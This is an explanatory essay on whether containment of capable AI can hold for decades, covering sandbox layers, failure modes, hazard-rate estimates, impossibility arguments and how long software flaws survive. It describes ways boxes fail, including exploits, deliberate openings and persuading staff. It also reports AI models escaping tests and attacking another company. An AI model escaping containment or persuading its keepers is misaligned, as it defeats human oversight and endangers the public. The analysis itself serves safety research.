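# Can containment of a capable AI system hold over decades?

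## What is AI containment, and what would holding for decades require?

AI containment, or AI boxing, means running an AI system inside barriers that limit it to the channels its operators allow. The system might answer questions, or write and run code on its own machine, but it can't reach the internet, the company's other computers or the controls of the box. Companies box coding agents to keep the agents' mistakes from affecting real files, and laboratories box new models because they have to test a model before they know how it behaves.

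Most people who have proposed containing AI wanted to do so only for a short time. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats containment as a way to test a system whose motives and abilities nobody yet understands. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work.) *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) calls containment "not a long-term solution" and treats it as a tool for the period before developers can build AI that reliably shares human values or accepts correction. But that period may be long. If nobody finds a way to check that a very capable system is trustworthy, anyone who runs it anyway depends on containment for as long as it runs.

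### From confined programs to boxed AI

The technical problem of containment predates any AI capable enough to need it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. The program could leak data through storage, such as a file that the owner reads later. It could also use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which can carry a few bits of information. The hardest leaks to stop use covert channels, which were not designed to carry information at all. Lampson's example was the program's effect on the machine's load, which a second program can measure.

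Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would stop all of these leaks. Lampson dismissed it as impractical, because even innocent requests to the operating system can leak, and proposed a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must itself be either confined or trusted. Every confined system therefore depends on something that is trusted but not confined. Engineers now call this the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a barrier to hold. Lampson thought a careful designer could block the covert channels too, though the burden might be heavy. Two years later, Steven Lipner was more pessimistic. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels imposes little burden, while closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably.

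The US Air Force had already studied how to make the part at the bottom trustworthy. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the work of a panel, which included Lipner, that assumed one of those users was malicious and could run any program. The panel built its plan on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what each program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, met none of these requirements. With its supporting software it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse; it did most of its work with the hardware's memory checks suspended; and attackers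 had repeatedly broken in.

The panel said that if a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, its security is still unknown. No such team had yet failed. The panel also listed what a reference monitor takes for granted: hardware that works properly, physical protection of the site, and correct identification of every user. These are easy to assume for a few months, but keeping them true for thirty years is a good part of the problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) restates the reference monitor principle for AI agents almost unchanged: a sandbox, meaning any restricted environment for running untrusted code, works only if it mediates every relevant effect.

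AI writers began debating confinement in the 1990s. The engineer Eric Drexler held that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to find a way out. The philosopher David Chalmers later described a "leakproof" arrangement in which people build the AI inside a simulated world, let nothing out, and watch how it behaves before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalise that idea as the AI Confinement Problem, with an AI in the place of Lampson's untrusted program. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), considered the narrower case of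 an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, list the strategies from this literature, including physical isolation, tight limits on what goes in and out, regular wiping of the system's memory, and the simulated world.

In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for IAI, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and aims only to give researchers "a little more time". Some later authors think containment is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), for example, argue this from the theory of computation in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

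AI containment also covers more than Lampson's problem, which was to stop a program from leaking its customer's data. In the 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues define containment as preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping the operators' observations of it accurate. A system that rewrites its own logs has therefore defeated the test even if it never reaches the internet. They reject the air gap, a physical disconnection from all networks, as a complete answer because it protects the outside world but not the test data or the test machine.

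### The layers of a box

A working containment system consists of layers, and an attack from inside has to get through them roughly in order. The table lists them from innermost to outermost.

| Layer | What it is | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that turns input into output | Nothing; this is what the box holds |
| Tool process | The program that runs the commands and code the model writes | Use of files, passwords or connections outside a fixed list |
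| Container | A sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel | Contact with other programs and files on the same machine |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer (the guest) with a kernel of its own | Contact with the host's kernel |
| Hypervisor | The software that runs the guest and separates it from the host | Guest control of real memory, processors and devices |
| Hardware | Processors, memory, devices and their built-in software | One program reading or altering another's memory |
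| Network | Cables, switches and filters | Traffic to any address the operators have not approved |
| Building | Walls, locks, shielding | New connections or equipment, stray radio signals |
| Staff | The people who read the output and hold the keys | Changes to any of the above without good reason |

The step from container to virtual machine matters because of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, processors and devices. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a kernel that the untrusted code shares with everything else, in the runtime of a programming language, or in a separate kernel for each job. One serious flaw in a shared kernel can open every container on the machine.

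Few AI systems in use have every layer of containment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a private copy of the files and limits on network use. It also describes agents that rely on permission settings, the strictest of which ask the user before every action. *SideKernel* reports, based partly on anecdote, that most people who use AI coding agents run no sandbox.

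At the other extreme, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a containment system for models that could threaten humanity. The model runs on its own processor cores, which have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. Every exchange with a device or network passes through a "port" that the hypervisor can watch and close. If the software and the chips both fail, physical devices can disconnect the network cables or flood the data center. They also want laws requiring dangerous models to run on such machines. Even this design depends on trusting many components, including the hypervisor, custom silicon, the physical safeguards and a detector of bad behavior whose workings the paper leaves open. Administrators are only partly trusted, so important decisions go to a vote. *Airlock* (2026) reduces the number of trusted components by using processor features that shield a virtual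 machine's memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor, but the processor itself must still be trusted.

### Three ways a box can fail

A barrier can break when code inside it uses a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone violate a security rule, to gain access or control that the barrier should have denied. This is an escape in the ordinary sense, and the kind most security research counts. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched the public database of vulnerabilities and found that every major sandbox and virtualization product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within two years.

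A barrier can also work as designed but have an opening in it. Some openings are accidental, such as a wrong setting or a control panel that the AI system can reach. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models reliably get out of containers with common mistakes like these. Operators may also leave a channel open on purpose, then find that it gives the system more access than they expected. For example, OpenAI reports that it switched off internet access in its sandboxes for some tasks but let models reach an internal package service to install software. This wasn't careless, but it made containment depend on the security of the package service as well as that of the sandbox.

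The last kind of failure can happen even if the box has no flaw and no badly placed opening. The system sends only what its operators allow, but the content causes harm when someone follows its advice, runs its code elsewhere, or, as a member of staff, accepts its argument for opening the box. The usual evidence on persuasion is a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and another plays the guard. Bloom and Multicore count five games by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. The guard gave in during many of these games, but not all. They show that some people can be talked into opening a box, but provide very little evidence of how often this would happen, because humans played the AI and the text of Yudkowsky's games is secret.

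Public records mostly capture broken barriers, so any failure rate based on them will undercount the other kinds of failure. A vulnerability in a widely used hypervisor gets a date, an identifying number and a public fix. A bad setting inside one company usually gets none of these, and a persuaded employee may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

### Why every working box has openings

Sealing the box completely would prevent all three, but then there would be no reason to have it. If people learn anything from the AI, even by watching a simulated world on a screen, information has left the box and can affect what they do next. Chalmers's leakproof world is the same idea as Lampson's total isolation, and both have this problem.

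Unless they seal an AI off completely, designers have to trade safety against usefulness. In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library, medium containment brings a noticeable loss of speed or convenience, and heavy containment severely limits what the system can do. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is a heavy form that would block most attempts at persuasion but make the AI hard to study and nearly useless as a worker. An air gap is less of a burden, though still a considerable one, and the paper notes that developers may create unplanned connections across it to get around technical problems. The 2017 guidelines describe the same danger for containers in general, which may be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher disables something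 important to get the job done.

That pressure favors adding openings to the containment, because each one makes the system more useful immediately but adds only a small chance of trouble later. If the system has to stay useful enough to justify running it for thirty years, its operators will face this tradeoff many times.

### Turning "decades" into a number

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that a barrier which has held so far will fail. If *h* is constant, the barrier lasts one year with probability 1 − *h* and *N* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*N*. If "holding for decades" means a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, then (1 − *h*)^30 = 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35% a year. This is equivalent to one failure for roughly every 285 years of operation.

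The 90% and the 30 years are both choices, and a one-in-ten chance of failure is a lenient standard for a system that could do irreversible harm. The table gives the chance that containment holds at other rates.

| Hazard rate per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

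The target applies to the whole box, so a single layer can fail more often than the target allows. Suppose two layers each fail in 5% of years, and operators notice and repair any broken layer before the year ends. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in the same year only 0.25% of the time, and the box meets the target. But if one failure in ten comes from a single flaw or event that defeats both layers at once, those failures alone occur in 0.5% of years, and the box misses the target. This is why the 2017 guidelines advise combining *dissimilar* mechanisms. With ten separate boxes, each needs a lower failure rate, about 0.035% a year, for all of them to last 30 years with 90% probability.

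Nobody can check such a rate directly. Even with no failures, it would take about 850 box-years of operation to show with 95% confidence that *h* is below 0.35%. A laboratory could run 850 boxes for one year, but it would learn nothing about ageing hardware, staff turnover or better attackers. The evidence has to come from barriers that people have attacked for a long time.

That record is relevant only if the contained AI is at least as good at finding flaws as the expert human attackers behind the record, which is what "capable" means here. This is a much lower bar than the superintelligence of the early papers, and the events of 2026 make it a practical one. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked another company. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents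 escaped* that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after a further escape.

Attackers of this kind also improve, so the rate may not stay constant. If *h* starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, it stays under the 0.35% threshold for the first decade, but the box has only a 65% chance of lasting 30 years. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws, which pushes the rate down.

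## Do any arguments settle the question in advance?

Nobody can directly measure a hazard rate of 0.35% a year, so an argument that settled the question without measurement would be very useful. Several writers have offered such arguments, and most conclude that containment of a sufficiently capable system must fail, while a few conclude that it could succeed.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues make the most formal case that containment will fail. They describe a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than the best human minds, as a program *R* that takes the state of the world *D* as input and acts on the world through its output. They define containment as having a control strategy that stops the program from acting when *R*(*D*) would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, a procedure that always finishes and correctly determines whether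 running *R* on *D* will harm humans.

No checker can do this for every program. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs and inputs. A perfect harm checker would solve it, as follows:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*. The aim is to find out whether *T* stops when it runs on *I*.
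2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, runs a routine called HarmHumans.
3. *T* can't hurt anyone by itself, because it computes in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops, and only then.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any *T* and *I*, which is impossible. So the checker can't exist.

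To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can run any program whatever, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans.

The proof in Alfonseca and colleagues' *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. The "busy beaver" problem, to which Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment, is another example. The problem is to find, among programs of a given size that eventually stop, the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. No procedure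 solves this for every size, and when they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states had resisted analysis. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof.

CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That would be hard to reconcile with current practice, since companies want coding agents to write and run new programs. Applying the distinction to the barrier is more promising. A processor can check each attempt to use memory against a table and refuse any that the table doesn't allow. It applies the same rule to a chess program, a virus and HaltHarm, without having to predict whether any of them will stop. In the terms of the proof, the barrier takes HarmHumans out of the language, and without that routine nobody can write the program in step 2. Step 3 itself assumes a working box, because *T* is harmless only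 if its isolation holds.

People can sometimes prove whether a barrier enforces its rule on every program, because the question is about one particular program, the barrier itself. One example is the isolation theorem for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which holds under stated assumptions.

The theorem does matter for output that operators deliberately let out of the box. If staff act on the system's advice, its output can again cause harm, and no procedure can correctly sort every possible output into safe and harmful. But operators can release only what they can show to be safe and refuse everything else. This makes the system less useful, because they will also refuse a lot of harmless material. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker will have an error rate above zero, but their proof allows all of those errors to be unnecessary refusals.

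Haider's later paper, *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, has a similar gap. It defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. That standard may well be impossible to meet, but a barrier can limit what a system does even if nobody can predict what it will try.

The theorem also applies equally to a system contained for an afternoon and one contained for thirty years, so we can't use it to tell a hazard rate of 0.1% from one of 20%. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are safe for practical purposes. They doubt this will hold for superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't answer that question.

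### Will a smarter system find a way out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system that knows facts about the world that its keepers don't would have options they couldn't list in advance or recognise when they saw them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* and LessWrong's related entry, *strong uncontainability*, use the example of cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but couldn't suggest an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise a drawing of one as a solution either, because it depends on facts about pressure and electricity that they don't know.

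Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on arguments and evidence from several fields to reach a similar conclusion, that people can't fully control advanced AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) grades systems by "escape potential", with conventional software at level 0 and an AGI that has the ability and drive to get through most security and containment measures at level 3. It calls indefinite confinement impossible at level 3, although people could still get limited benefit from a contained AGI. This conclusion depends largely on how level 3 is defined, because a system that can get through most barriers can get through a particular one only if that barrier has a flaw the system can exploit.

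A commenter on Alexey Turchin's post *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety* imagined an AI that could send only 40 characters at a time, using letters and spaces, to a group of gatekeepers who each held a separate key. The commenter expected people to say that the AI would still find a way out because it is much smarter. The commenter argued that this is a reason not to rely on the box, but that it doesn't prove a way out exists.

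Greater intelligence helps a system find hard-to-find flaws in its containment, but only if those flaws exist. To see how much this matters, suppose the number of usable flaws in a box follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent rare events) with mean *m*. Suppose the system inside finds each flaw at a rate *r* per year, and nobody repairs old flaws or adds new ones. The chance that the box holds for *t* years is then exp(−*m*(1 − e^(−*rt*))). As *r* grows, this falls towards e^(−*m*), the chance that the box had no usable flaws to begin with. The table gives the chance of holding for 30 years.

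| Average usable flaws, *m* | Finds each at 1% a year | Finds each at 10% a year | Finds all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 77% | 39% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 91% | 90% |

An attacker's skill matters a great deal when a design has three usable flaws on average, but little when it has 0.1. A box can therefore meet the 90% standard even against a system that finds every flaw, but only if its builders leave no more than about one usable flaw per ten designs.

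Yudkowsky's argument still has force, because *m* has to include flaws of kinds nobody has thought of. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can search the whole game. But Arbital notes that a computer playing tic-tac-toe is also a physical object in a much more complicated world, and a proof about the game doesn't cover the machine. The LessWrong entry gives reasons for doubt in both directions. Earlier generations were wrong to think they had the final laws of nature, but chemistry is well enough understood that no amount of intelligence should turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It leaves open whether the best justified confidence in a sandbox with no rich output channels is "more like 20% or 80%", a difference that could affect whether to rely on one.

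Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make another argument, which doesn't depend on a flaw in the containment. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the claim that a sealed AI is useless. For the AI to invent new technology, they argue, someone must build things that no human fully understands, and the AI then acts on the world through that person. The argument is persuasive for inventions of that kind but weaker for work that people can check without trusting its source, such as a formal proof that a small program can verify. How much a channel reduces safety depends on how much of its content the people outside can check, so there are options between a useless AI and an uncontained one.

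### Limits that apply to any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* for RAND, an American research organisation. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards based on those limits. They don't expect perfect containment, but hope to block or delay harmful actions and make them easier to detect.

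In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities increase, up to the invention of new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They move their keys offline, shield the equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a string of truly random bits as long as the message, which they combine with the message and never reuse.

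The one-time pad shows that a security scheme can have no flaw for an AI to find. For any intercepted text, each possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. An AI that intercepts the text therefore learns nothing about the message beyond its length, however much computing power it has. This holds only if the key is random, secret and used once, so the sender and receiver have to protect the key. The pad also only stops an AI from reading a secret, whereas people containing an AI want to read its output and need to know whether it's safe to act on.

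Critics of the RAND work object that human attackers have already got past several of the safeguards it favors. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, cites the Stuxnet virus, which reached Iranian infrastructure without an internet connection. The critics add that encryption fails if someone gives away the key, and that the repeated security reviews RAND calls for may take years, which would be too slow if AI abilities rose quickly. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer a partial reply to the worry about people. They say that persuasion might fail and might expose the attempt, and that requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder.

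Arguments from computational difficulty have a further weakness. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the claim that steeply rising computing costs will keep AI weak, partly because small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that hardness results mainly describe how fully general methods perform as problems grow, and that a particular case may have a shortcut. The halting argument has the same gap. Alfonseca and colleagues reason from "no method works for every program" to pessimism about containing a particular system, which is no more valid without knowledge of that system than a defender's confidence in a particular safeguard because "no fast method works for every case".

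The physical limits mean that no amount of intelligence could defeat every possible barrier. They don't show that anyone has built a barrier that a system could defeat only by breaking those limits. RAND's own programme page, *Planning and Preparedness*, still asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

### One box or millions

Turchin's view lies in between. Replying to the commenter with the 40-character box, he conceded in *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety* that he might have overstated his doubts. He said boxing could be an effective "local and one-time solution, but not for millions AIs and decades". He noted that similar methods had kept nuclear plants and bombs from causing large-scale catastrophes for about 70 years. In the post itself, he also describes a 1961 accident in which a nuclear bomb fell in the United States and three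 of its four safeguards failed, but the last one held. Unlike a bomb, though, a capable AI could look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

Turchin quantifies this by counting uses. If each use of a powerful AI carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90%. For 10,000 uses, it falls to 37%. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day for 30 years is used almost 11 million times, so the risk per use would have to be about one in 100 million to give a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophic error throughout.

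Layers might help reach such figures. Turchin calculates that if 30 independent measures each fail 90% of the time, they all fail together only about 4% of the time. That result depends heavily on the measures being independent, and his own post gives a reason to doubt that they are, because each level an AI breaks gives it more power against the next. He also guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and safe to contain, but that one equal to more than 1,000 could break most of the defenses he lists.

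Turchin says that with millions of AIs running for many years, any containment system will eventually break. This is true if the yearly risk of failure never drops below some fixed level above zero, but it needn't be true if the risk falls fast enough. If a box has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and the chance halves every year after that, it has about a 98% chance of never failing. Repeated attempts to break a box also don't add risk if it has no usable flaw. But if millions of boxes share a design, attackers get millions of chances to find the same flaw. Turchin and Denkenberger also point out in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that boxing one AI doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

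### The premises that depend on evidence

The disagreement therefore rests on premises that only experience can support. The case for inevitable failure holds only if usable flaws remain in even the best barriers and a capable system finds them within the period that matters. The case for lasting containment holds only if repairs remove flaws faster than updates add them and real hardware behaves as the proofs about it assume. Both depend on how often one event defeats several layers and how many openings operators add over the years. Yudkowsky's side has begun to cite events. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to the escapes at OpenAI, which by their account began in May 2026, two months before the July attack.

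## How long do flaws survive in hardened software, and do they run out?

Whether containment can hold for decades depends partly on how many usable flaws remain in software that people have defended for years, and on who finds them first. Researchers have counted such flaws since the early 2000s, but could count only those already found. In 2026, AI systems searched some of the same software and found old flaws that earlier searches had missed.

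### How long zero-days stayed secret

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. Outsiders can rarely study zero-days because their holders have a reason to keep quiet. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, uses data that a vulnerability research group shared on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, 40% of them were still unknown to the public.

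Ablon and Bogart found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that a quarter of the flaws were disclosed within 1.51 years and another quarter stayed private for more than 9.5 years. These figures fit a roughly constant chance of disclosure, about 14% to 17% a year, so a flaw that had stayed private for five years was about as likely to be disclosed in the next year as a newly discovered one.

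The report also estimated how often a second party finds the same flaw. Outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. That is less than half the rate that the average lifetime implies, so the data support a range of discovery rates better than a single figure.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may not be typical. The dataset also shows when flaws became public, which is only a stand-in for how often rival attackers find them in secret. Brown, of the security firm Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience zero-days last closer to one year, and three at most.

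RAND measured from when somebody found the flaw, so the flaw itself was older. The maintainers of curl, a program and software library for transferring data, record when each vulnerability entered their code. Curl is among the most heavily tested programs of its kind. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) that the median age of a curl vulnerability when reported was six to seven years, and the average was about eight.

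If these figures carry over to the software that contains an AI system, a usable flaw could stay open for most of a decade. Two teams of human attackers seldom found the same flaw, which partly offset that risk. This low overlap offers much less protection against a system that can search the whole codebase many times over.

### Does software get safer as it ages?

Flaws can last for years even while they are running out. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They followed fifteen versions over 7.5 years and worked out when each line of code and each reported vulnerability had first appeared. In the newest version, 61% of the lines dated from before the study period and had not changed since. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% were also that old. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old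 flaws were becoming less frequent.

Rescorla's earlier study of other data, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. If they do, finding and patching flaws hardly improves the program. But a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, was more hopeful. It extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, though newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. The improvement seems to have come mainly from repairing old code.

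All of this research relied on reported flaws. A fall in reports can mean that few flaws are left, or that the remaining ones are too hard for the people looking to find. Nobody could tell which was true until a better searcher came along.

### What AI searches found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. To test the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*) put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They repeated this many times, starting each run on a different file.

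About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash other people's machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. OpenBSD's developers introduced the flaw in 1998, so it was in the code for nearly the whole span of both OpenBSD studies, but neither could count it because it was still undiscovered.

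FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video, contained a 16-year-old flaw. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues found this flaw and several others in several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000. They didn't consider it critical, but it shows that maintenance can turn a harmless old mistake into a security problem. A programmer made the mistake in 2003, and it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganized the code.

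The oldest finds of the year came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account by AISLE, a security company whose AI system found all twelve zero-days that OpenSSL announced in January. Three had been in the code since 1998–2000, and OpenSSL had inherited one from an earlier library. Teams including Google's had audited this code for over two decades and fuzzed it for millions of processor-hours.

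Most of these flaws would not let a contained system escape. A flaw that only crashes a machine, for example, doesn't give an attacker control of it. But models are getting better at turning flaws into working attacks, or exploits. Starting from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts. Anthropic ran this test with the browser's own sandbox switched off, so the result measures only one step of a real attack. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a hypervisor in commercial use, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

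### A quiet record may mean that few people looked

Counts of known vulnerabilities rise with the effort people put into searching. As of mid-2025, the most vulnerabilities curl had fixed in a year was 24, in 2016, partly because of a security audit. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, November 2026) reports 81 confirmed so far that year. The increase came from better searching, since the code can't have become three times worse in a year. Some of the flaws found were very old. AISLE (2026) reported one that had first shipped in curl in March 2001.

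Public disclosures of vulnerabilities also rose across the industry. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 from the start of 2026 to November 13, over twice the total for all of 2025.

Under the Poisson model from the previous section, a record with no known breaches is weak evidence that a design is secure. Suppose a design starts with three usable flaws on average, and the people searching have a one-in-five chance of finding and repairing each one. After their search, 2.4 flaws remain on average, even if they found none. To reduce the average to 0.1, the level at which a box could meet the 90% standard against any attacker, they would have to find and repair about 97% of the flaws. The lack of known breaches is therefore reassuring only if we know how good the search was, and before 2026 most people overestimated that.

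Cryptography is one of the few barriers whose decline people can measure before it fails. A box might use RSA, a common cryptographic method, to check that commands and software updates come from its operators. RSA is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes, and researchers publish the largest such numbers they have factored. The public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose to 896 bits. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829, and 1,024 bits takes about 30 times as much as 896. Standards bodies advised users more than a decade ago to stop using 1,024-bit keys, well before the record came close to that size. Unlike most builders of barriers, cryptographers can choose a safety margin. A 2,048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work to break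 as a 1,024-bit one, unless someone finds a better method.

### Are the flaws running out?

A program has a finite number of flaws, and an AI system that finds one for an attacker could have found it for the defenders first. If defenders fix flaws faster than they add new ones, the number remaining should fall. The best example so far is Mozilla's Firefox. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) notes that the April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, after about two months of work by more than 100 developers.

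Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools can find nearly all of them, only recent mistakes should soon be left to find, so the average age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. In curl, neither that average nor the number of bug fixes was falling yet. Stenberg warned that one project is a very weak basis for statistics.

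A few days later, a scan of curl suggested that this project, by contrast, was running out of flaws. Someone with access to Mythos Preview had scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed with only one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg called the excitement about the model mostly marketing. He also said that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, so Mythos was searching code after other tools had caught the easier mistakes.

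Curl's next release, on June 24, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever for one version. AISLE had found six of them, including the one from March 2001, which Mythos must have missed. SecurityWeek lists four of the 18 as medium severity and the rest as low. The release after that fixed nine more in curl and its library, and Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 more for October. The project brought that release forward because one of the 22 was a high-severity flaw, only the third in curl since 2021.

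A nearly clean scan is therefore weak evidence of clean code, even when a leading model does the scanning. The maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, known as pancake, fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found early in 2026. That autumn he signed up for Anthropic's scanning service and received 372 reports, none of which he judged to be false. Different systems find different flaws, so a contained AI might find some that all its keepers' tools missed.

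Curl shows some signs of progress. In November, Anthropic's service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, partly because they had raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. All five confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity.

New code brings new flaws. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports 19,671 changes in the kernel's latest round of additions, which brought it to more than 41 million lines. Rewriting old programs in a safer language would prevent only some flaws. Of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, Stenberg attributed 14 to memory-handling mistakes that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented. The other 67 were errors possible in any language.

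### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders gain nothing from finding a flaw until they have repaired it and installed the repair. Anthropic's published figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software show how slow those later steps are. The May figures come from Help Net Security's article and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
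|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real on review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

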